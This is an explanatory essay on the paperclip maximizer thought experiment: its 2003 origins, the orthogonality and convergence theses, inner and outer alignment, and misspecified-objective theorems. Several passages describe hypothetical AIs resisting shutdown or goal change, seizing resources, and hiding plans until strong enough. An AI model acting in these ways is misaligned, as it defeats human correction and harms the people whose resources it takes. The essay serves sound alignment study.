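# The paperclip maximizer: how its lesson changed as AI moved to deep learning

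## The thought experiment and the terms needed to follow it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, used paperclips as an example on a mailing list the same year. People have drawn quite different lessons from the story, and some regard it as an example of how not to think about AI.

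In the thought experiment, somebody switches on a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its final goal is to make paperclips. At first it makes them in the ordinary way, limited by the supply of wire, electricity and factory space. A cleverer system could get round those limits, so it improves itself. It gets hold of more steel, and then of the mines and power stations needed to produce it. People might object and turn it off, which would stop it making paperclips, so it makes sure that nobody can. In Bostrom's version, it eventually converts the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People die, though the AI never hates them, because they need the same land, energy and matter, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to leave them any.

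The thought experiment deliberately uses a dull object. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of this discussion, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build an AI to make as many of them as possible, and because they carry no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

### What it means to maximize something

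"Maximizer" is a technical term here, based on the economic idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. An ideal agent takes whichever action makes that number highest on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A second wiki entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the AI in the story a very simple utility function: the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts.

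This example leaves out the seconds and allows only three outcomes for the coming year. The factory runs as usual and makes 1 million paperclips, people switch the AI off at the start and it makes none, or the AI seizes a region's whole steel supply and makes 1 billion. If the AI works as usual, there is a 99% chance of the normal year and a 1% chance that somebody switches it off anyway. If it tries to seize the steel, it has a 10% chance of succeeding and is otherwise switched off. Working as usual yields 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 paperclips on average, while trying to seize the steel yields 0.10 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000,000. The table compares these figures with those for two other utility functions.

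| Utility function | Work as usual | Go for the steel |
|---|---|---|
| One point per paperclip | 990,000 | 100,000,000 |
| One point per paperclip, nothing after the first million | 990,000 | 100,000 |
| One point per paperclip, minus 10 billion if people lose their steel | 990,000 | −900,000,000 |

With one point per paperclip, the AI tries to take the steel, even though the attempt fails nine times in ten. The function has no entry for the people who needed the steel, so their loss doesn't count against the plan. If the function counted that loss, the AI would leave the steel alone.

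Capping the points also makes the AI in the example above leave the steel alone, but Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a cap adds less safety than one might think. An AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had really made 32, and then check again, for as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. The capped AI in the example would still gain 10,000 points by making sure that nobody can switch it off.

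In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would move towards maximizing expected utility, however they were built. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources and get nothing in return if it does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and never end up better off by their own lights. Omohundro argued that an AI able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone out to exploit them, or if it has a policy of not betting. The theorem therefore describes an ideal, and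 we need evidence to tell how close any real system comes to it.

### The two theses

Even if we assume that the AI maximizes something, the story needs two further claims to get from a silly goal to a catastrophe. Each claim supports a different step in the argument.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It is a reply to the objection that anything clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to care about paperclips. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is much narrower than wisdom. He borrowed an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Perhaps such a man is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom allowed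 for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It does not imply that paperclip goals are likely or that engineers could give an AI any goal they like, and Bostrom said so in a footnote. He separately held that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than humanlike values. That engineering claim may have been reasonable in 2012, but one can reject it and still accept the orthogonality thesis.

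Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example was a robot whose only goal is chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its chess, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the point about self-protection to a single conditional and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, while very smart people continued to dispute it.

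Bostrom lists five convergent means: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's present goals is perhaps the least obvious. A paperclip maximizer would resist having its goal replaced with concern for human welfare, because it would judge the change by its current goal and expect fewer paperclips to result.

Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that retellings tend to omit. It applies to many agents and a wide range of goals and situations, but not to all of them. An agent that has no easy way to gather resources, or that faces rivals as strong as itself, may do better to leave things as they are. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return serves many human purposes, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

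Neither thesis explains how an AI would acquire a goal like making paperclips. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could have such a goal, and the convergence thesis describes what would probably follow if it did. Omohundro told his audience that it made no difference whether a system used neural networks or theorem provers. But his argument assumes the system already has a goal, because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal.

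Bostrom mentioned two ways one might know an AI's goal beforehand. Competent designers might have put it there, or the AI might be a digital copy of a human brain and inherit that person's motives. Current language models fit neither description well, although their developers try to shape them and the models get a great deal from people.

### Where a goal could enter a trained system

In a hand-written program, the goal can be a line of code. The programmer defines the score as the number of paperclips, and a planning routine searches for actions with a high score. Editing that line changes the goal.

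A neural network has no such line. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers show the network examples, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Developers still write down a score, but they write it into the training procedure, which produces a set of weights that did well by that score.

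It is then an open question whether the network has a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. People designed the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, and it does so very well, but it isn't pursuing a goal. A trained network might not be pursuing one either. Or training might have produced a procedure inside the network that searches possible plans for ones that serve some objective. That objective would be whatever happened to produce good results in training, rather than one a programmer specified.

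Developers build a current language model in stages, and a goal could enter differently at each. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. The result, called a base model, continues documents and does not follow instructions. Pretraining scores the model only on how well it predicts the next piece of text, so there is no obvious place here for a goal about the outside world, like having more paperclips. But people in texts have goals, and good prediction requires keeping track of them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what both of them want. The researchers think that pretraining teaches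 a model to simulate many such characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

If they are right, a model acquires goals along with characters, and one of those characters is the paperclip maximizer. Marks and colleagues started a passage of private reasoning for the model Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal. They let the model finish the sentence, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training had encouraged that goal, and think it much more likely that the model drew on familiar stories about AI.

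The model is then fine-tuned on human examples, learning to imitate good answers that people have written. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that this step teaches the model how to respond to instructions, but not which of two responses is better. And for qualities like tone or harmlessness, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is hard to write down a single correct response to imitate. So developers also collect ratings. People compare pairs or sets of answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Its predictions become the score for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The goal can now go wrong at several points, because the second model only approximates the raters' judgments, and those judgments only approximate what the developers want.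 In *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that this may make helpfulness easier to train than honesty, since an overseer can see whether the model finished a task but often cannot tell whether it was honest.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming. The score depends on whether the answer is correct or the program works, rather than on whether people liked the response. This stage most resembles the old picture of an agent working towards an outcome, and it has grown in importance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of recent progress to training after pretraining and to extra computation when the model is used.

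Kokotajlo's candidates for the goal that training might produce include the goals in the developers' written guidelines, the goals they actually had in mind, a high score for its own sake, and proxy goals. A proxy goal goes along with the intended goal in training but may diverge from it elsewhere. Resources and knowledge are possible proxies because they help with so many tasks. Kokotajlo asks why the model would end up with a substitute, since the intended goal would have earned a high score in training too. He calls himself extremely uncertain. In a summary of its *persona selection model*, Anthropic also leaves open whether later training gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer and more intensive training of that sort will make models less like human characters.

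### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use two terms to distinguish the ways this can go wrong. Outer alignment means that the objective used in training or programming matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the goal the trained system ends up with matches the objective it was trained on.

A father wants his daughter to keep her room tidy, so he gives her pocket money every Sunday that the floor is clear. She pushes everything under the bed. That is a failure of outer alignment, because the rule he pays by leaves out most of what he means by tidy. He improves the rule by also checking under the bed and in the wardrobe, and for years the room is spotless every Sunday. She may have come to care about order or about pocket money, but the room would look the same on Sundays either way. Then she moves out, the payments stop, and her new room is a mess. That is a failure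 of inner alignment, because the improved rule was fine but she had learned a different goal from the one it rewarded.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze for the same purpose. A system is rewarded for reaching a door, and in training all the doors are red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to a door or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. Both goals would have earned the same scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment only for networks that run their own search over possible plans or actions, but many people now use the term more loosely, for whatever goal a trained system has picked up.

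The paperclip story can illustrate either kind of failure. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun introduces it as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. Most people seem to have first encountered it that way. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that the lesson was meant to be about inner alignment.

That gives two of the three readings of the story. In the misstated-goal reading, people give the AI a goal that leaves out what they care about, and it pursues the goal as given. In the learned-goal reading, people train the AI toward a sensible goal, but it ends up with a different one that nobody chose. In the strawman reading, the story doesn't describe any system that people build, or it misstates the beliefs of researchers who worry about AI.

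We know the goal of the AI in the story, but nothing about how it came to have that goal. Companies now train AI systems on an enormous quantity of human writing, then on human examples and ratings, before setting them to work on tasks. The question for each of the three readings is whether it fits systems trained on human data.

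## What the 2003 texts say and the later dispute over their meaning

Nobody asks an AI for paperclips in the two earliest known texts of the paperclip story, a message that Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list in March 2003 and the paper that Bostrom presented at a conference that summer. The request appears in later retellings, such as the one in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the designers of a factory AI give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky has since complained that the popular version, in which somebody asks an AI for paperclips and gets far too many, misses his point. An editor of LessWrong's wiki renamed its entry to match his account, which some members of the forum think was a mistake.

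### Yudkowsky's message

The Extropians list was an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky was arguing there about hostile AIs, and someone seems to have credited such machines with various admirable qualities. He replied that he would be less disturbed if he thought they would have any of these qualities. He expected "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems extremely stupid to us only because we judge it with our full moral outlook.

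Yudkowsky argued that a being without our moral feelings would see nothing stupid in making endless paperclips, however clever it was, so we can't count on its cleverness to give it better goals. He did not explain how the AI got its goal, but his argument works equally well whether a programmer typed it in or it came out of some process that nobody controlled. He also mentioned paperclips without introducing the example, which could mean that he had used it before, or only that he was writing informally in an email.

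He said a little more the following winter on SL4, a mailing list he had founded. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) discussed whether copies of one AI, spread across distant galaxies, would keep wanting the same thing. Another member, Keith Henson, doubted it. He suggested that an AI that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers because they do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson's AI treats paperclips as a way to hold paper together, whereas a paperclip maximizer wants them for their own sake and has no reason to ask what they are for. Learning more about the world makes it better at producing paperclips but doesn't change its goal.

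Two remarks in that message bear on the later dispute. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course", which suggests that someone would build the maximizer deliberately. He also guessed that Henson had in mind a method like reinforcement on neural networks, which doesn't cleanly separate what a system knows from how it scores outcomes. His own example kept the two separate, with one part of the AI predicting what would happen and another counting the paperclips. The example shows what sort of machine he was picturing in 2004, but not who or what had set it to count paperclips.

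### Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's paper is only a few pages long, and he warned readers to expect no more than a "cartoonish sketch" of selected ideas. He mentions paperclips twice.

Paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence differs from other technologies, under the point that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom gave two examples. A superintelligence could have the highest goal of serving humanity, with no wish to revolt or to free itself. Or its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would fight any attempt to change that goal. Retellings usually leave out the obedient machine, though it supports the same claim. People who expect an AI servant to resent its masters, or a paperclip maximizer to get bored, mistakenly assume that an AI must have humanlike motives.

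Bostrom returns to paperclips near the end, where he considers how people might fail to give a superintelligence a philanthropic goal. Its creators might choose to have it serve only themselves. Or well-meaning programmers might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The resulting AI's top goal would be to make paperclips, and it would start turning the earth into paperclip factories.

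So Bostrom's version includes a human error but no order for paperclips. He did not explain what the programmers were trying to build or where they went wrong. They may have wanted an AI to run an office and written a score that counted the paperclips in the cupboard, or they may have written a good score that a bug replaced with another. In both cases, the fault would lie in something people designed. The office example would fit the misstated-goal reading, but the bug is harder to classify because nobody stated the wrong goal and no training produced it.

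The popular version does have some support a few lines later. Bostrom described a subtler failure, a false utopia that we might welcome now but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. He then warned that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. A reader of that warning could easily conclude that someone had wished for the paperclips.

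Bostrom's paper also recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, because this would make it stable. A friendly AI would judge any change to its top goal by that goal, just as the paperclip maximizer would, and so it would stay friendly, much as a true friend wants to go on caring about you. Humans have so many competing drives that we may have no top goal at all, so the argument need not apply to us. Bostrom was recommending the maximizer's architecture with a better goal. He had in mind an AI whose designers could choose its goal, which made that choice enormously important.

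Bostrom also suggested that people would not always have to spell out exactly what they wanted. They could ask the superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request, or to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. This would reduce the danger from clumsy wording. He assumed that a superintelligence could understand people very well, which is hard to reconcile with the common idea that the AI in the story is too literal-minded to do so. But he added straight afterwards that this ability was no excuse for carelessness about its top goal. An AI whose top goal was already to make paperclips could work out what its programmers had meant, but it would have no reason to act on the answer.

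In the paper, Bostrom concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### Who was first

Yudkowsky's message is more than four months older than Bostrom's presentation. The conference ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003 in Baden-Baden, Germany, and archived copies of Bostrom's website indicate that he put the paper online between 29 July and 5 August. But academics usually write conference papers months ahead, so he could have come up with the example before March. Bostrom cited two of Yudkowsky's writings but credited nobody with the paperclip example. The two men may have thought of it independently, or one may have heard it from the other in an unrecorded conversation.

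Yudkowsky believes he came up with the example. The writer and podcast host Sam Harris asked him about it in an interview, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but allowed that it could still be Bostrom. He thought the idea had probably started on a mailing list. Somebody had searched the list's archives, and if the idea started there, Yudkowsky was the first to say "paperclips".

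In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message of his. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, which then turned out to be most efficiently satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. This description is much more specific than anything in the March 2003 message, so finding the older message would help settle both what he meant and when he thought of it. There is no public sign that anyone has collected the money.

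One participant in the dispute had an AI model search both mailing lists and compile a timeline. The dates of the conference and the website also come from this timeline. The search found no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003. However, the timeline has at least one error: it puts the first discussion of paperclip maximizers on SL4 in June 2004, but Yudkowsky was already replying to other people about them there on 15 February that year. The search missed that message even though the word occurs in it several times, so it could have missed an older one too. Its failure to find the message Yudkowsky remembers is therefore weak evidence that the message never existed.

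### What Yudkowsky says he meant

In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky recalls that the example began as a reply to someone who argued that we have no business constraining things smarter than ourselves, and that they would surely create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky had some sympathy with the sentiment but thought it was wrong about what AIs would do. He worried that such an AI would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip. As people retold the story, he said, it became one about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory.

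He objected to the factory because he thought the first general AI would come from a laboratory that set out to build one, not from factory software that became intelligent by itself. He also objected to the idea that someone would order the AI to make paperclips. He thought the people in such laboratories weren't foolish enough to do that, or to tell it to make money or end all war. But they might well fail to give the AI a particular goal that it would keep and carry out in the real world. The AI would then do something random instead, and "paperclips" stood for any such outcome that was worthless even by very broad-minded standards.

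In a tweet of December 2018, Yudkowsky described the molecular shapes as giving the most utility per gram. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram, and a gram of steel contains roughly 10²² atoms. If a shape made of 10,000 atoms counted for as much as a whole paperclip, the same gram would yield about a billion billion of them. An AI maximizing their number would have no reason to make them bigger. The small size isn't essential to the worry, though, because a universe full of giant, pointless clocks would be no better for us.

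By October 2022 Yudkowsky was describing the intended lesson in terms of inner alignment. When he complained about the popular version on Twitter that month, someone replied with what sounded like the standard account. He called it "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and called its lesson "false and not valuable". This baffled some LessWrong readers, who had met the standard account in nearly every introduction to the subject. One wondered why he had let it stand for so long. He had objected to it at least as early as the 2018 interview, but that was 15 years after the message on the Extropians list.

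Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" in 2019, so the 2003 texts could not have used it, though the idea could have existed before the name. The problem Yudkowsky described to Harris was also broader than inner alignment. An AI might have a random goal because training produced one by accident, because its engineers never found a workable way to write down the goal they wanted, or because it lost the right goal while rewriting itself. Only the first is clearly a failure of inner alignment, and he did not single it out in that part of the interview.

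His account only partly fits what he wrote at the time. In March 2003 he was answering someone who seems to have thought too well of hostile AIs, and he did use paperclips as an example of something worthless. But he did not mention the randomly rolled utility function or the molecules, or give any sign that the builders had been aiming at something else. His 2004 remark about not building a paperclip optimizer points, if anything, the other way, though it is weak evidence because it was an aside in an argument about galaxies.

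The interview also helps explain why the two lessons keep getting mixed up. Soon after Yudkowsky rejected the story about the order, he and Harris were discussing AIs with goals that people had given them. Harris worried about an AI that we tell to cure Alzheimer's disease and that won't let us turn it off. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, and brought up the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a machine can't bring the coffee if it's dead. He added that this assumed you had told it only to bring the coffee.

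Most of Yudkowsky's defence of the paperclip maximizer in that part of the interview did not depend on where its goal came from. He asked Harris to imagine a visitor from another dimension who offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would go on growing food and doing research, because otherwise they would make fewer. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as people who made them only for the money, and that it would not need any defect in its reasoning to do so. This is the orthogonality thesis, the same point he and Bostrom had both used paperclips to make in 2003.

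### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong's wiki entry was called "Paperclip maximizer" until one of its editors, Raymond Arnold, rewrote it around the phrase "squiggle maximizer". His edits are undated in the entry's history, but the new text was in place by 5 April 2023. The table shows who is credited with the idea, and how its original lesson is described, in the older entry and the edit history.

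| Version | Credit for the idea | Original lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Before the renaming | "First described by Bostrom (2003)" | No claim about inner or outer alignment |
| Arnold's rewriting | Conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, around 2003 | Inner alignment, presented as fact |
| Arnold's next edit | Yudkowsky, on the Extropians list | Inner alignment, as Yudkowsky "has since stated" |

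Arnold's second edit improved the note on the lesson by turning a claim about history into a report of what Yudkowsky says. According to the LessWrong entry, Yudkowsky first mentioned the squiggle maximizer, defined as an AI that collects as many molecular squiggles as it can, on the Extropians list. But his message was about paperclips and didn't mention squiggles. The rewriting was also incomplete, since further down the entry still describes the AI improving itself in order to have more paperclips and still quotes Bostrom's line about turning the earth into paperclip factories.

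One reasonable argument for a new name is that people who hear about a paperclip maximizer tend to assume somebody asked for paperclips. They then observe, correctly, that no sensible company would give a powerful AI that instruction, and some of them conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The word "squiggles" makes it much clearer that the goal is an accident, because nobody would ask for squiggles. Some on the forum also blame the misunderstanding on the repeated use of one example, since listeners could have worked out which features mattered if writers had used several different objects.

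Critics of the renaming mostly accept that accidental goals deserve a word, but they think the editors should have given squiggles a separate entry. In their view, an AI that follows a foolish instruction is a different idea from an AI that picks up a goal nobody intended, and the first idea is useful in its own right, if only as an introductory example for newcomers. Even if both ideas came from the same message, nobody would be obliged to use the words in their original sense. The entry is also a tag for posts, so renaming it relabeled other people's writing. LessWrong now files "Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers" (2010) and "Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers" (2011) under squiggles.

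One critic went further and took the two 2003 texts as evidence that Yudkowsky's memory is wrong, because Bostrom's AI goes wrong through bad design and Yudkowsky's message gives no context. The critic also allowed that Bostrom might have misunderstood an earlier thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. The evidence is weak because Bostrom's paper shows only what Bostrom meant, and Yudkowsky could have meant something else by the same example a few months earlier. But the critics are right that nothing found so far from 2003 shows Yudkowsky's intention. The only evidence for it is his own account, given many years later, and the older message that might confirm it is still missing.

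The safest choice for the original lesson is the one that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky put in writing in 2003, that a highly intelligent system can have a worthless goal. Bostrom added that an AI might come to have such a goal through a design error. In popular retellings, the goal comes from a person's request instead. This is a real change, but a smaller one than Yudkowsky's complaint suggests, because people were already to blame for the goal in Bostrom's version.

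## First reading: an AI is given the wrong goal

In this reading, people give an AI a goal that omits something they care about, and the AI is powerful enough to pursue that goal exactly as given. The argument is much stronger when the goal sounds harmless or even includes a limit, as in several examples Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The version in which somebody orders endless paperclips is easy to mock, because nobody sensible would do that.

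### Harmless goals and their worst solutions

Suppose programmers tell an AI to make people smile, probably expecting it to tell jokes. The AI could do this more reliably by paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers forbid tampering with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom called this perverse instantiation, which means that an AI achieves its goal in a way that the people who set the goal would reject.

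The philosopher John Danaher discussed these examples in a commentary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He thought the trouble comes from how much people leave unsaid. We share so many assumptions about how to make somebody smile that we never think of most of the possible methods. An AI without those assumptions might consider all of them. Each new prohibition rules out one bad method and the AI moves on to the next, so the programmers would have to think of every bad method in advance.

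Bostrom (2014) also imagined an AI whose goal is to please its project's sponsor. While the AI is weak, the best way to do this is to be useful and good company, so everything seems to be going well. Later it works out that it could please the sponsor far more by rewiring his brain, which would leave him a "grinning idiot". If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it has a reason to hide the idea until it is. Years of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that the programmers had chosen the right goal.

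A mistake in an AI's goal can make the AI dangerous rather than broken, because it leaves the AI's other abilities intact. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrated this in *Superintelligence 12* with a satellite navigation device. If you cross the wires inside it, it probably won't work at all, but if you type in the wrong address, which is like giving an AI the wrong goal, it will guide you very efficiently to the wrong place.

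How much harm a small mistake would do is a separate question. Yudkowsky compared human values to a telephone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Some of our values may be like that, but surely not all of them. An AI that got our taste in wallpaper slightly wrong would not cause a catastrophe. Bostrom himself thought that many failures would be benign, and that the dangerous ones would need an AI powerful enough to overcome all resistance.

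### One million paperclips

Bostrom's second problem, infrastructure profusion, is that an AI might use enormous resources to pursue a modest-sounding goal. An AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the solar system into a computer to work on it. An AI told to maximize its own reward signal might seize control of the signal, set it to its maximum, and then take whatever resources would help keep it there. The factory AI that maximizes paperclips is another example.

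Bostrom argued that asking for a fixed number of paperclips would not make the AI stop. As in his example of 32 paperclips, it could always check again, because its senses might be faulty. If the goal were at least a million paperclips, it would keep making more in case it had fallen short. If the goal were exactly a million, extra paperclips would violate it, so the AI would keep counting instead.

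Suppose the AI gets a billion points if exactly one million paperclips exist, and nothing otherwise. It has made them, and it is 99.9999% sure that the number is right. If it stops now, its expected score is 999,999,000 points, which is 1,000 short of the maximum. Suppose also that each recount would find and correct nine-tenths of any remaining errors. The first recount cuts the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million, which is worth 900 points. The second is worth 90, and the third is worth 9.

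| Recount | Chance of success afterwards | Gain if recounts are free | Gain if each costs 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.99999% | 900 | 800 |
| Second | 99.999999% | 90 | −10 |
| Third | 99.9999999% | 9 | −91 |

If the AI loses no points for recounting, it never stops. All the recounts it could ever do are worth less than 1,000 points in total, a millionth of the value of the goal, and a person would have stopped long before. But the AI compares another recount with doing nothing, which gains it no points. When ordinary counting can add little more, it can build better instruments, or a huge computer to work out whether it has overlooked some obscure way of being wrong. Those need energy and materials, and the AI loses no points for using them.

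The AI would stop if it lost points for each recount. With a penalty of 100 points, it would recount only once. Even a one-point penalty would stop it after three recounts, because the fourth would gain only 0.9 points. This is probably the biggest weakness in the argument that a bounded goal is no safer than an unbounded one. However, a penalty discourages only the actions it covers. If the AI loses points for using electricity from the grid but not for using sunlight, it has a reason to cover the fields with solar panels.

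Suppose instead that the AI has a "good enough" threshold: it gets its billion points as soon as it is 95% sure of success, and nothing extra for being surer. It passed that mark long ago, so it gains nothing from another recount, but it loses nothing either. If running the factory normally gives a 97% chance of success and seizing a region's steel gives 99.99%, both plans earn the full billion, and the AI has no reason under this rule to prefer either. Bostrom similarly argued that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95% in a way people would find natural. A lot then depends on how the AI breaks ties. The first adequate plan it finds may well be an ordinary one, but if it looks for the plan with the fewest drawbacks, somebody again has to decide what counts as a drawback.

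Grace suggested short time horizons as another limit. If the AI's goal is only about how many paperclips exist at midnight, recounting them the next morning is pointless, though the AI could still do a lot of damage before midnight. Danaher admitted he didn't know what to make of this. He noted that Bostrom treated the risk as serious however far-fetched the possibilities became, and added that Bostrom might be right.

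### King Midas and the missing variable

Stuart Russell's favourite version of the warning is the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, quotes him on one of the most common mistakes, "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about". The idea is much older than computers, and Grace pointed out that genies are famous for granting wishes in this way.

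In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, Russell put the point mathematically. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those other variables, we may hate the result.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this has to happen. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. Because resources are limited, past a certain point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The person gives a robot an objective that always rewards more of some attributes but leaves out the others, and the robot raises its score as high as it can.

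Their first theorem is that if the world settles down under the robot's control, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If some missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score. The world would therefore not yet have settled down.

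Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. The table uses example starting values, with revenue and engagement low and diversity and well-being high, and no value can fall below zero.

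| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement were so low that raising them was worth the sacrifice. Anyone who checked on it midway would be pleased. After that, its score keeps rising but the results get worse for the designers, who end up worse off than if they had never switched it on.

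The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that at least one missing attribute can fall a very long way, and that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Human survival seems to meet the first requirement fairly well, since an AI that wants land, energy and atoms for paperclips can take all of ours.

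The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If a missing attribute shares no resources with the ones in the objective, the robot has no reason to change it. The objective must also reward every increase, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot with a "good enough" threshold. A penalty on resource use puts some of the missing attributes back into the objective, which is why it helped with the paperclips. One NeurIPS reviewer (2020) summarized the main result as roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad outcomes are reachable, which makes it sound less surprising. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) was favourable overall but noted a concern about whether the results apply to real systems.

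Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two solutions. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it, so that a higher score is a real improvement. This would be hard to arrange because nobody has a full list of those attributes. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective as the world changes, which works if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. In the recommender example, the designers would step in around the midway point. But the robot must also let them step in, and according to the instrumental convergence thesis, a capable agent would have a reason not to. Russell's remedy is meant to address this problem. A machine that is uncertain what people want has a reason to ask permission and accept correction, because it can learn something about its real objective from being corrected.

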